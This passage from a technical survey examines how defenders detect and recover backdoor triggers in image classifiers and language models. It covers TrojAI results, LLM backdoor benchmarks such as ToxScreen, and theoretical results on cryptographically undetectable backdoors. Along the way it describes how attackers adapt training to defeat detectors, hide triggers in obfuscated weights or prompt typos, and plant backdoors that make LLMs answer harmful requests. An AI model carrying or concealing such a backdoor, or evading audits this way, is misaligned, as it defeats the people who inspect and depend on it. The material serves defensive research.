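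The attacker's losses may be specific to this setting. A faint trigger looks very similar to its near misses, and the company trains only a small part of the model, so the model may not be able to separate the two cleanly. BELT's attacker, by contrast, trained a whole network with a bold patch and lost almost nothing. Jindal and colleagues also trained against random near misses, not against the patterns that CLIP-Inspector finds. An attacker who ran CLIP-Inspector during training, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did with Neural Cleanse, would be a harder test of it.

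### Triggers hidden among ordinary features

Some attackers hide the trigger among features that the model already uses. CASSOCK places its trigger over the features that identify the image's original class, like parts of a face. HCB uses an ordinary feature, such as a smile, as the trigger. A search that pushes images towards the target class may then recover the target person's face instead of the trigger.

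*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the direction of the search by pushing each image away from its own class, without choosing a destination, and recording which class the model predicts next. Images affected by a backdoor should switch to the attacker's target class sooner and more often. Because the search doesn't aim at the target's face, it is less likely to draw that face, and the defender doesn't have to repeat the search for every class.

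A second stage finds where the trigger is. The defender trains their own model fₛ on a small clean dataset, changes the image x slightly at each location i to obtain xᵢ, and computes

Eᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ − ‖fₛ(x) − fₛ(xᵢ)‖.

Ordinary features affect both models, so subtraction removes much of their influence. The trigger should affect only the suspect model f. The method keeps locations with intermediate scores, because Sun and colleagues expect leftover ordinary features to score highest and noise lowest. It then repeats the search at those locations only. BTI-DBF has a similar aim, but separates features inside the network instead of locations in the image.

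On face-recognition models, Isolate Trigger correctly identified 99% of the poisoned classes for both CASSOCK and HCB. Neural Cleanse identified 95% for CASSOCK and 72% for HCB, so the improvement was large only for HCB. Unlearning with the recovered triggers lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.2% for CASSOCK and 1.8% for HCB, and reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.01 points. Sun and colleagues note that once the target is known, even unlearning with random images can bring the ASR below 30%. Successful unlearning therefore doesn't prove that the trigger was recovered accurately, although these results are much better than random images would give.

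The first stage took about half a second per face image, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse. The second took 541 seconds, so the defender runs it only on images from suspicious classes.

Sun and colleagues argue that attackers may be unable to evade the method, because they can disguise a trigger but can't do without one. However, the experiments with GRASP show that a search can fail to find a trigger that exists. Sun and colleagues' list of six attacks includes neither GRASP nor BELT. The method also assumes that the model responds less strongly to the trigger than to ordinary features, since attackers usually train the backdoor much more briefly. An attacker who trained it for longer might break that assumption.

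### Reading the trigger from the weights

Narrowing a trigger works against searches that follow a gradient through possible inputs. Khilar (2026) avoids such a search in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The defender has the suspect fine-tuned language model, the trusted base model it came from, and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The defender never runs the suspect model.

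For every token k in the vocabulary, the method asks how strongly fine-tuning changed an early layer's response to it:

σ(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M · x(k)‖.

Here M runs over the matrices that receive the layer's input, ΔW_M is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference weights, and x(k) is the layer's typical input for the token, measured on the base model. Raw scores are misleading because all models fine-tuned from the same base tend to change in similar ways. Khilar therefore converts them to

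z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's mean and standard deviation in comparisons between clean models. The output is the token with the highest z in any of the layers checked, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar's backdoors make a model agree with a user's wrong answer. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two model families, the returned token was part of the trigger. These triggers were already narrow in one respect, because the training data paired decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", with honest answers. The backdoors still had an attack success rate close to 100%, probably because a model can tell different phrases apart more easily than it can tell a faint image pattern from its near misses.

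The method also withstood several attackers who tried to keep the trigger out of the layers it reads. It recovered a trigger token in 12 of 14 cases when they left the earliest layers unchanged during fine-tuning, and in 10 of 12 when they disguised this by later retraining those layers on clean data. But two attackers who planned their training around the method's details defeated it completely, at least one of them without weakening the backdoor.

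Khilar also tried more elaborate rules for choosing which layers to read, based on how much each layer of the suspect model had changed. Attackers could influence those choices too, so Khilar recommends letting the suspect model affect them as little as possible. The largest model tested had only about 0.5 billion parameters, and all the experiments used one artificial question-answering task. Finding the token doesn't repair the model, and even restoring all the weights that the method reads to their original values left the ASR at 97%.

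## How well does trigger recovery perform in shared tests?

Most results so far come from a method's own developers, whose comparisons usually favour it. Evaluations by people who aren't promoting a particular defence are more reliable, but few exist.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began the largest of these evaluations, TrojAI, in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of competitive rounds, each with its own task and collection of models. The test team, led by the US standards institute NIST, produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They ranged from models with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

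In most rounds, NIST published one set of models for research teams to develop their detectors on and kept two more sets secret. Teams submitted their software, and NIST ran it offline on the first secret set, so nobody could examine those models by hand. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and see their scores, so they could gradually tune a detector to the secret models. NIST used the second secret set to check for this.

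For each model, a detector gave the probability p that it had a backdoor. NIST first ranked the detectors by cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −average of [ y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ],

where y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes are expensive: giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, and 0.999 adds 6.9. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities that NIST later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector orders the models. Suppose a detector gives every clean model 0.90 and every backdoored model 0.95. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but with equal numbers of each its cross-entropy is 1.18, worse than always answering 0.5. A defender with one suspect model would also need to know where to put the threshold, which AUC doesn't measure.

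Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results for 17 rounds. The table shows the best entry in each.

| Task | Rounds | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.30 to 0.48 |
| Language tasks, such as sentiment and question answering | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 | 0.28 and 0.17 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.11 and 0.06 |
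| Android malware detection | 1 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Network traffic | 1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The best AUC was above 0.9 in 15 of the 17 rounds, but scores varied widely between teams. In one image round, three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. In another, a team with an AUC of 0.71 had a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it must have been confidently wrong about many models.

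The table probably makes inversion look better than it was. TrojAI produced 25 datasets for detection rounds, and the list of inversion results omits eight of them. Reese and colleagues say only that inversion achieved acceptable results in more than half of the rounds, so the missing eight may include failures.

Some methods that don't recover a trigger also scored among the highest. For reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, the research institute SRI measured how strongly each part of the agent's view affected its decisions. In one example, a clean agent's decisions showed that it was avoiding lava, while a backdoored agent's did not. For large language models, Purdue University used BAIT, which reconstructs the target, and SRI looked for text that the model had memorised unusually well. The secret test set in that round contained only 12 models.

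### Object detection and the cost of searching

The search can grow quickly in object detection, where a detector draws many boxes on an image and labels each one. The defender has to guess which kind of object carries the trigger, what the model mistakes it for, and which box to alter. NIST allowed 10 minutes per model in the first of these rounds, but existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours.

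Purdue's ODSCAN made the search practical by reducing the time to a few minutes. It tries for a few steps to push all the boxes towards the target, then continues only with those for which the model's confidence in the target stands out. ODSCAN often recovered only an approximation of the trigger, with an ASR of 50% to 70%. Ordinary adversarial patches could also exceed 50%, so ODSCAN considers the model's confidence in individual boxes as well as the ASR.

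False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, partly because searches mistook natural features for triggers. Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to tell the two apart by comparing images from different classes. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between two classes, also swap the model's predictions. If a recovered trigger relies on mostly the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as a natural difference between the classes. Adding this check improved ABS's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

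### Comparing inversion with weight analysis

Several TrojAI teams looked for backdoors in a model's weights instead of searching over inputs. They summarised the weights with statistics such as averages and singular values, then trained a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Once trained, the classifier can check a new model very quickly.

Neither weight analysis nor inversion was consistently better. In a 2022 image-classification round, weight analysis reached an AUC of 0.99 and inversion 0.86. Both scored 0.96 in the first object-detection round. In the second, inversion scored 0.93 and the best weight-analysis result was 0.75, with one otherwise successful method falling to 0.52. The first object-detection round used one dataset and two model designs, so a classifier could learn what a typical clean model looked like, while the second used several datasets and more designs.

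Weight analysis also works best when all the models have the same starting point. The changes made by fine-tuning a shared original are easy to compare, but models trained from scratch may arrange the same functions in a different order. On one set of MNIST models trained from scratch, a weight classifier's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 when the researchers sorted the weights by size first.

Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. Inversion can also produce a trigger for the defender to examine, while weight analysis gives only a probability. They suggest using weight analysis to screen many models and inversion to check the suspicious ones.

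They report that inversion fails on large or inconsistent triggers, several triggers with the same target, and triggers that look like ordinary data, and that it is also limited by the computation and tuning it needs. This mostly matches the earlier experiments. One of the programme's own teams developed GRASP, which narrows a trigger to defeat gradient searches.

They are much more pessimistic about large language models than an AUC of 1.00 would suggest. They say that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible because there are so many possible prompts and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. The backdoored models in the language-model round used fixed sentences as triggers and targets, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well detection would work in those harder cases.

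### How the choice of test changes the ranking

TrojAI teams faced the same models, but researchers choose their own for published papers, which makes the results hard to compare. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used the full ImageNet collection of 1,000 classes. Only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run, and nine papers measured how noticeable the attack was. The newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dated from 2021.

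The review found that about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, which contradicts the claim in its introduction that such tests almost never happen. But even a weak test, such as *CLIP-Inspector*'s random near misses, would be enough for a paper to be counted.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments, testing 15 defences at their default settings against five attacks, across four model designs and three datasets. The next table shows averages for four of the defences. NAD and I-BAU repair a model after training, PDB acts during training, and Metasift acts before training. The ranges for CIFAR-100 cover attacks that poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data.

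| Defence | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 | ASR on CIFAR-100 | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 62% to 65% | 21% to 33% | Severe loss of clean accuracy |
| PDB | 61% to 65% | 21% to 37% | Did not finish within 10 hours |
| I-BAU | 38% to 40% | 25% to 26% | Clean accuracy near zero |
| Metasift | 9% to 13% | 8% to 68% | Clean accuracy 66% to 80%, ASR at most 1% |

Metasift did poorly on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet. I-BAU mostly preserved accuracy in its developers' CIFAR-10 tests, but it left CIFAR-100 models with an accuracy of about 39%, while some defences that barely affected the backdoor kept about 80%. Results also depended on the model's design. Many defences that preserved accuracy in conventional image networks on MNIST reduced it sharply in a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

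To measure how well default settings carry over to new data, Abad and colleagues calculated

MADS = average of | ASR on one dataset − mean ASR across datasets |.

The average covers all datasets and experiments. A defence that leaves an ASR of 5%, 10% and 90% on three datasets has a mean of 35% and a MADS of about 37 points. Results for most defences varied considerably. A low MADS isn't necessarily good, because a defence can leave a similarly low ASR everywhere by ruining the model. I-BAU's MADS was close to zero partly for this reason.

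Over ten runs of the same BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy mostly stayed stable. A ranking based on a single run may therefore be partly due to chance.

A smaller test compared Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and a newer detector, BAN. They found backdoors from the BadNets and AdvDoor attacks in several model designs, but missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, which poisons images without changing their labels. The test used only poisoned models, so it doesn't show how often the detectors would flag clean ones.

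The default settings probably made several defences look worse than they could be, as Abad and colleagues acknowledge. But a defender can't easily choose better settings without knowing what attack to expect. The experiments also covered only images and a small share of the published defences.

Language-model tests have a similar weakness. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensively an attacker trains a model on poisoned data. Existing detectors did well with the usual benchmark settings but significantly worse when the training was either more or less intensive than that.

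### Searching 800 language models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a broader test for language models. They trained roughly 800 backdoored versions of six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, write very negative responses, or disparage a particular person. Some triggers were fixed, such as the word "pls" or a phrase giving the year as 2027. Others were a group of related names, a style of slang, or the subject of the conversation.

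The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. They have no training data and no clean version of the model to compare it with. This setup is closer to an outside auditor's position than many earlier tests are.

Hughes and colleagues first tried three searches that use gradients to optimise a prompt. One was GCG, which adjusts a five-token suffix to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the searches recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, text that makes a model misbehave without using the backdoor.

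A simple look-up did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. The planted trigger had the highest ASR in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and was in the top three in 17. The ASR can therefore often identify a trigger that is already on the list, but the test doesn't show that a defender could find an unknown phrase, since the researchers supplied both the trigger and its position in the prompt. A defender would need another source of candidates, such as the leaked text that Microsoft's scanner uses.

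The look-up worked poorly when many other strings had the same effect as the trigger. In one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. For the same model's harmful-request backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues' claim that the look-up recovers triggers wherever the backdoor is effective is true only if the trigger clearly outperforms ordinary jailbreaks. Some attacks also barely worked. The strongest attempt to make the 70-billion-parameter model write negative responses had an ASR of only 8%.

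To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how closely a behaviour depends on both the input and the weights. They first calculate B, the strength of the internal signal for a behaviour such as refusing a request. They then compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x  and  ρ(c) = σ₁(with candidate c) / σ₁(without it),

where θ is the weights, x is the input and σ₁ is the largest singular value of M. In other words, σ₁ measures how much a small change to the input can alter the effect of the weights on the behaviour. A planted trigger seems to bypass the usual refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁ and gives a small ρ.

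Keeping only candidates with an ASR of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper describes the method with a stricter ρ cutoff of 0.70, and it doesn't report a test of the 0.80 cutoff on new models. The filter also can't find a trigger that isn't among the candidates.

Triggers based on meaning were sometimes easier to notice because they spread to related ideas. A Llama model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to names for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. The backdoor that makes a model disparage Elon Musk was harder to find because it has no added phrase, and a defender who doesn't suspect that he is the target has little reason to test prompts about him.

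Other signs might reveal tampering without identifying the trigger. Some backdoors changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark, by up to 10%. But this comparison used a clean model trained the same way, which the defender in this test doesn't have. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though a model that almost any string can jailbreak deserves suspicion.

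### Protecting a model without finding the trigger

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *REFINE* that a defender of an image classifier who only wants correct predictions may not need to recover the trigger. They consider defences that leave the model unchanged and clean each image before classification. Inversion-based versions recover a trigger, then train a generator to remove it from images.

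Cleaning inputs can fail if the search finds a working trigger that differs from the planted one. Chen and colleagues used BTI-DBF on a backdoor whose trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty. The recovered pattern looked quite different, and the generator left much of the planted trigger in place. If the search finds an adversarial perturbation instead, cleaning may damage ordinary features without affecting the backdoor. Unlearning depends less on recovering the exact trigger, because training a model to resist one working trigger can also weaken its response to others.

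Simply distorting every image has a different drawback. Mild distortion may leave the trigger intact, while strong distortion makes the image harder to classify. REFINE gets around this by changing what the model's answers mean:

prediction = M(F(T(x))).

The network T rewrites the image x, the suspect model F classifies the result, and M translates the predicted class using a shuffled list of classes. For example, T turns a picture of a cat into a pattern that F classifies as "airplane", and M translates "airplane" back to "cat". Only T needs training. It learns from unlabelled clean images, using F's predictions on them as labels. An extra loss term keeps rewritten images of the same class similar.

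The shuffling forces T to change every image substantially. Without it, T could leave an image and its trigger almost unchanged. In a test on CIFAR-10, removing the shuffling raised the attack success rate from 0.7% to 70.8% for BadNets and from 0.9% to 99.5% for WaNet.

The comparison with inversion-based cleaning covered seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on 50 classes from ImageNet. These are some of the results, with clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent.

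| Dataset and attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 91 / 100 | 76 / 37 | 86 / 23 | 89 / 6 | 90 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 91 / 100 | 87 / 89 | 84 / 53 | 87 / 62 | 90 / 2 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 91 / 100 | 84 / 6 | 86 / 7 | 89 / 4 | 90 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 92 / 96 | 84 / 39 | 75 / 2 | 90 / 89 | 91 / 1 |
| ImageNet, blended | 66 / 99 | 63 / 97 | 61 / 98 | 65 / 98 | 67 / 1 |
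| ImageNet, WaNet | 67 / 99 | 62 / 92 | 62 / 95 | 66 / 92 | 66 / 1 |

TrojAI's measure of repair, called fidelity, combines the two numbers:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this gives 0.98 for REFINE and 0.92 for BTI-DBF; for the blended trigger, it gives 0.97 and 0.37. REFINE's ASR stayed below 3% in all 14 cases. However, REFINE's developers ran these tests and combined Neural Cleanse and UNICORN with a cleaning step from BTI-DBF. The results are therefore stronger evidence against cleaning images with recovered triggers than against unlearning.

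Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about REFINE and trains the backdoored model with a simulated version of it. The ASR after REFINE was still about 1%, perhaps because the defender chooses a new random shuffle that the attacker can't predict. The attack lowered the model's original accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 92% to 85%. There is no proof that a better attack would fail.

REFINE needs a lot of clean data. The main tests assumed a large unlabelled collection similar to the training set. When REFINE had only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the ASR for BadNets stayed below 3%, but accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. REFINE took 37 minutes to prepare, compared with 15 for BTI-DBF, but then added less than a millisecond per image.

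Because REFINE doesn't look for the trigger, the defender doesn't learn whether the model has a backdoor or which class an attacker chose, and has no pattern to search for in training data or past inputs. The defender may also lose some accuracy protecting a model that was already clean. The suspect model's weights stay the same, so anyone who runs it without REFINE is still exposed to any backdoor it has.

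## What does a recovered trigger prove, and can recovery be impossible?

A successful search gives the defender a pattern and its attack success rate (ASR). A high ASR is evidence that the pattern changes the model's output, but not that someone deliberately backdoored the model or that the pattern is the trigger the attacker planted.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What the defender can do with it |
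|---|---|---|
| The pattern changes the output | A high ASR on inputs that the search did not use | Try unlearning with the pattern |
| Someone backdoored the model | Poisoned training data, or a comparison with honest models trained on similar data | Reject the supplier |
| The pattern is the planted trigger | Poisoned examples, or triggered inputs from a real attack | Look for past attacks in stored inputs |

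### An honest model with a one-pixel trigger

In the five-pixel classifier, the term 6x₅ was a backdoor because an attacker had trained it in. Suppose instead that there was no attacker, but every photograph of the target class came from one camera that leaves a bright dot in the corner, and the photographs of the other class came from cameras that don't. Ordinary training on these images could give x₅ the same weight of 6.

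The dot now makes the model predict the target class on every image, while forcing the other class takes three pixels. A defence that compares trigger sizes would flag this model, even though nobody planted a backdoor in it. Further tests of the model can't rule out a planted backdoor, because its weights are identical to the backdoored model's.

The training data would settle the question, because images with a dot have correct labels in the honest dataset, while many of them have wrong labels in a BadNets dataset. Comparing the suspect model with a clean one helps only if the clean model was trained on similar data. The dot would not affect a clean model trained on photographs from other cameras, so the defender might wrongly accuse the supplier.

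Identifying the planted trigger is harder still. Researchers who plant a trigger can compare it with the recovered pattern, but a defender usually has nothing to compare the pattern with. A very high ASR doesn't prove that the recovered pattern is the planted one, since optimised triggers sometimes work better than the original and fragments of a trigger phrase can work just as well as the whole.

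### Do alternative triggers use the backdoor?

Even if a model has a backdoor, a pattern that causes a misclassification may not activate it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues give the example of an altered image of a cat that a model classifies as a dog. The alteration might have activated a backdoor, or it might have exploited the features the model learned for recognizing dogs.

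They tried to separate the two by looking at the model's internal features φ(x). They averaged the features of triggered images, subtracted the average for clean images, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a "backdoor direction" d. In one BadNets model, they moved the features of clean images along d. The average probability of the target rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

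Their search, called the feature-guided attack (FGA), then alters an image to

maximise over x:  −L(f(x), t) + β · ⟨φ(x), d⟩,

with a limit on how far each pixel may change. The first term favours the target class t. The second, with weight β, favours features that lie further along d. The search needs the original trigger to calculate d, so it's a way to study backdoors rather than a way for a defender to find them.

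Abad and colleagues used FGA on CIFAR-10 models with four kinds of backdoor after two repair methods had apparently succeeded.

| Repair method | ASR of the planted trigger after repair | ASR of FGA after repair |
|---|---|---|
| NAD | 8% to 10% | 63% to 85% |
| BAN | 9% to 21% | 74% to 87% |

They conclude that the repairs removed the trigger but left the backdoor. This may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. FGA makes a new pattern for each image, and small changes made for a single image can fool clean models too. The researchers checked that the planted triggers fail on clean models, but they don't report running FGA on one. Without that comparison, ordinary adversarial examples could account for most of the 63% to 87%.

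The direction d doesn't rule this out. The researchers found that moving along d mainly raises the target's score, and ordinary features of the target class might do the same. At one point they define the backdoor region as all features that the model assigns to the target, which would include those of honest images of that class. They also say they prove that alternative triggers are inevitable. They reasonably assume that a trigger keeps working after small changes and that many different inputs can produce the same shift in features, but these assumptions leave open how different an alternative trigger can be from the original.

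A single new pattern that worked on many images would be much better evidence, provided the same search could not find one in clean models. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such universal patterns to future work.

They also perturbed images to make the model misclassify them, without choosing which wrong class it should pick, and the backdoor's target was among the classes it picked least often. *Isolate Trigger* and InverTune both assume that such perturbations favour the target. InverTune uses one perturbation for many images and tests a different kind of model, which may explain the difference, but this clue is evidently not reliable for detection everywhere.

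### One repair, several triggers

Suppose the five-pixel classifier had a sixth pixel, also dark in clean images, and that both dark pixels fed one internal unit:

h = max(x₅, x₆),

with 6h in the margin instead of 6x₅. Either pixel alone now forces the target. A defender finds x₅ and fine-tunes the model on images with x₅ lit and correct labels. Training could cut the connection from x₅ to h, which leaves x₆ working, or it could shrink the weight of 6, which disables both. The two changes fit the repair data equally well.

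In the Trojan Square model, the planted trigger rarely worked after unlearning with Neural Cleanse's pattern, but it usually still worked after pruning based on the same pattern.

Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned models on FGA's patterns with correct labels. Afterward, the same patterns still worked at least 95% of the time in CIFAR-10 models with BadNets, blended or warping triggers. For input-aware triggers, the patterns' ASR fell to 18% in one type of network but only to 76% in another. Each pattern was made for one image, so the model may have had no common feature to unlearn. Unlearning with one pattern that works on many images might therefore still work.

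Finding the part of a model that detects a trigger may not be enough to repair the model either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switch to another language when the input contains a trigger word. The internal features that revealed the trigger differed from those that controlled the switch. The features that revealed the trigger can help an auditor notice triggered inputs, but changing them may not remove the behaviour.

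After a repair, a defender should therefore search again from new starting points. They should also run the search on a clean model that has gone through the same repair, because some patterns will make any model predict a particular class.

### How many questions does recovery take?

A defender without the weights can learn about a model only from its answers. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok ask how many queries such a defender needs. The defender knows the target, a list of candidate triggers, and how each of H possible models would answer every query, but not which of those models is the suspect model. Each query puts one candidate trigger on an image and returns the predicted class. The defender has unlimited computing power and can choose each query based on earlier answers.

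The goal is any candidate with an ASR of at least τ, whether or not it is the planted trigger. The paper bounds

Q*(δ) is the smallest q such that some strategy, using at most q queries, returns a working trigger with probability at least 1 − δ on each of the H models.

The main theorem compares two families of models, called FAST and SLOW. Each candidate has the same ASR in the corresponding models of both families. If the suspect is a random member of its family, each query also has the same chance of returning each class. By these measures, the two recovery problems look identical. But when the defender must always succeed (δ = 0) and H is at least 12,

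Q* = log₂(2H/3) for FAST  and  Q* = H/3 − 1 for SLOW.

If the defender learns only whether the answer was the target, both families need H − 1 queries.

The case of 24 models shows where the difference comes from. Sixteen of them, numbered 0 to 15, are harder to identify than the other eight, which return different classes. In the FAST family, four of the queries each reveal one binary digit of the model's number. Model 11 is 1011 in binary, which gives the digits 1, 1, 0 and 1 from right to left. After these four answers, the defender knows the model and can name its working trigger without trying it.

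In the SLOW family, each of the corresponding queries also splits the sixteen models into two groups of eight, but the groups overlap so that six models can remain after the best two queries. Each further query separates only one of these from the rest. Five more queries are then enough, because the last model needs no test, for a total of seven. With yes-or-no answers, each query tests a single candidate, so the defender may have to try 23 of the 24.

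Hwang and Seok also trained CIFAR-10 networks to behave like these families. All 6,048 answers they checked matched the design, and each working trigger had an ASR above 99.9%. The exact query counts in the table therefore apply to these networks.

| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Either family, yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The gap keeps growing with H, and it remains if the defender accepts any fixed chance of failure below 1. It also remains in a variant where each model has two working triggers, so the defender can succeed without identifying the model. The theorem shows that ASR alone can't predict how hard a trigger is to find. It doesn't provide a practical search method, since no real defender knows the answers of every model they might face.

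The paper also gives a bound for a defender who lacks this knowledge and simply tries random candidates. Let ρ be the share of candidates that work, and suppose that every candidate's ASR is at least η away from the threshold τ. It is then enough to test

L = ln(2/δ) / ρ candidates  on  r = ln(4L/δ) / (2η²) images each,

with both numbers rounded up. If 1% of candidates work, η is 0.2 and the defender accepts a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 369 candidates on 129 images each, or about 48,000 queries. If only one candidate in a billion works, L rises to about 3.7 billion. Random search always succeeds eventually when the list contains a working trigger, but the number of queries can quickly become impractical.

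### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography can make the search impractical even for a defender with a very fast computer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

| Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1] |  is negligible.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ, where λ is a security setting that determines, for instance, the length of the attacker's secret key. The definition compares two ways of producing a model, so it covers every efficient test, including those not yet invented.

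Their results and a later extension rest on different assumptions and defeat different observers. Some of the backdoors are also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

| Result | Models covered | Assumption | Observer defeated | Non-replicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, 2022 | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | One who can only query the model | Yes |
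| Random-feature backdoor, 2022 | Models trained on random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices are hard in the worst case | One with the weights and the training data | No |
| Obfuscation backdoor, 2024 | Any neural network that the supplier obfuscates before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | One with the weights and architecture | Yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The signature backdoor also guarantees that, even with the weights, no efficient procedure without the key can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the weights, so an auditor might notice something odd in the network but still couldn't recover a trigger.

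A random Fourier features model is a simple model with one layer of randomly chosen features, and training sets only its output weights. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. An efficient search that found triggers in backdoored models but not in honest ones would distinguish the two, so the theorem rules out such a search in this case. However, the trigger is the same small change for every input, so anyone who sees one image before and after the change can copy it.

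The triggers in this construction are also much smaller than the changes predicted in theory to fool ordinary models. For an input with n numbers, the trigger's size is roughly n^ε, where the attacker chooses a small ε, while the change needed to fool an ordinary model is roughly √n. If n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these sizes are about 2.5 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) greatly widens the range of models in which a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who reads the weights. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand, and a supplier might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody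 can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. The theorem compares a backdoored network with a clean one that the supplier has also obfuscated, so it does not cover a buyer who accepts only unobfuscated networks.

Their extension to language models also assumes that a secret code can be hidden in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, for example through the presence or absence of particular typing errors. They leave open what non-replicability should mean for text. They also describe their constructions as purely theoretical, so their work does not show that current commercial models contain such backdoors.

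Repairing a model by further training may also fail. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss. Unlearning would leave such a model unchanged, although a defender who checked the weights would notice this.

### Why ordinary poisoning is different

These attackers write the backdoor into the network or choose its random numbers, rather than relying on poisoned labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through labels can't get the same kind of protection.

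Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, with V(x) = 1 if it is. The attacker gives the training program m examples labelled according to V, and the resulting model follows the rule on new inputs. Suppose a defender has m labelled examples of the same kind. They can run the same program and obtain a model that also follows the rule. If the program misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly reacts to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's total error is at most

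ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

With half the inputs triggered, ε₁ = 5% and ε₀ = 1%, the average is 3%. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install by poisoning. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers for training, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models partly memorised their training examples, classifying 82% to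 87% of them correctly, but both sides' models were about 50% accurate on new lists, no better than guessing.

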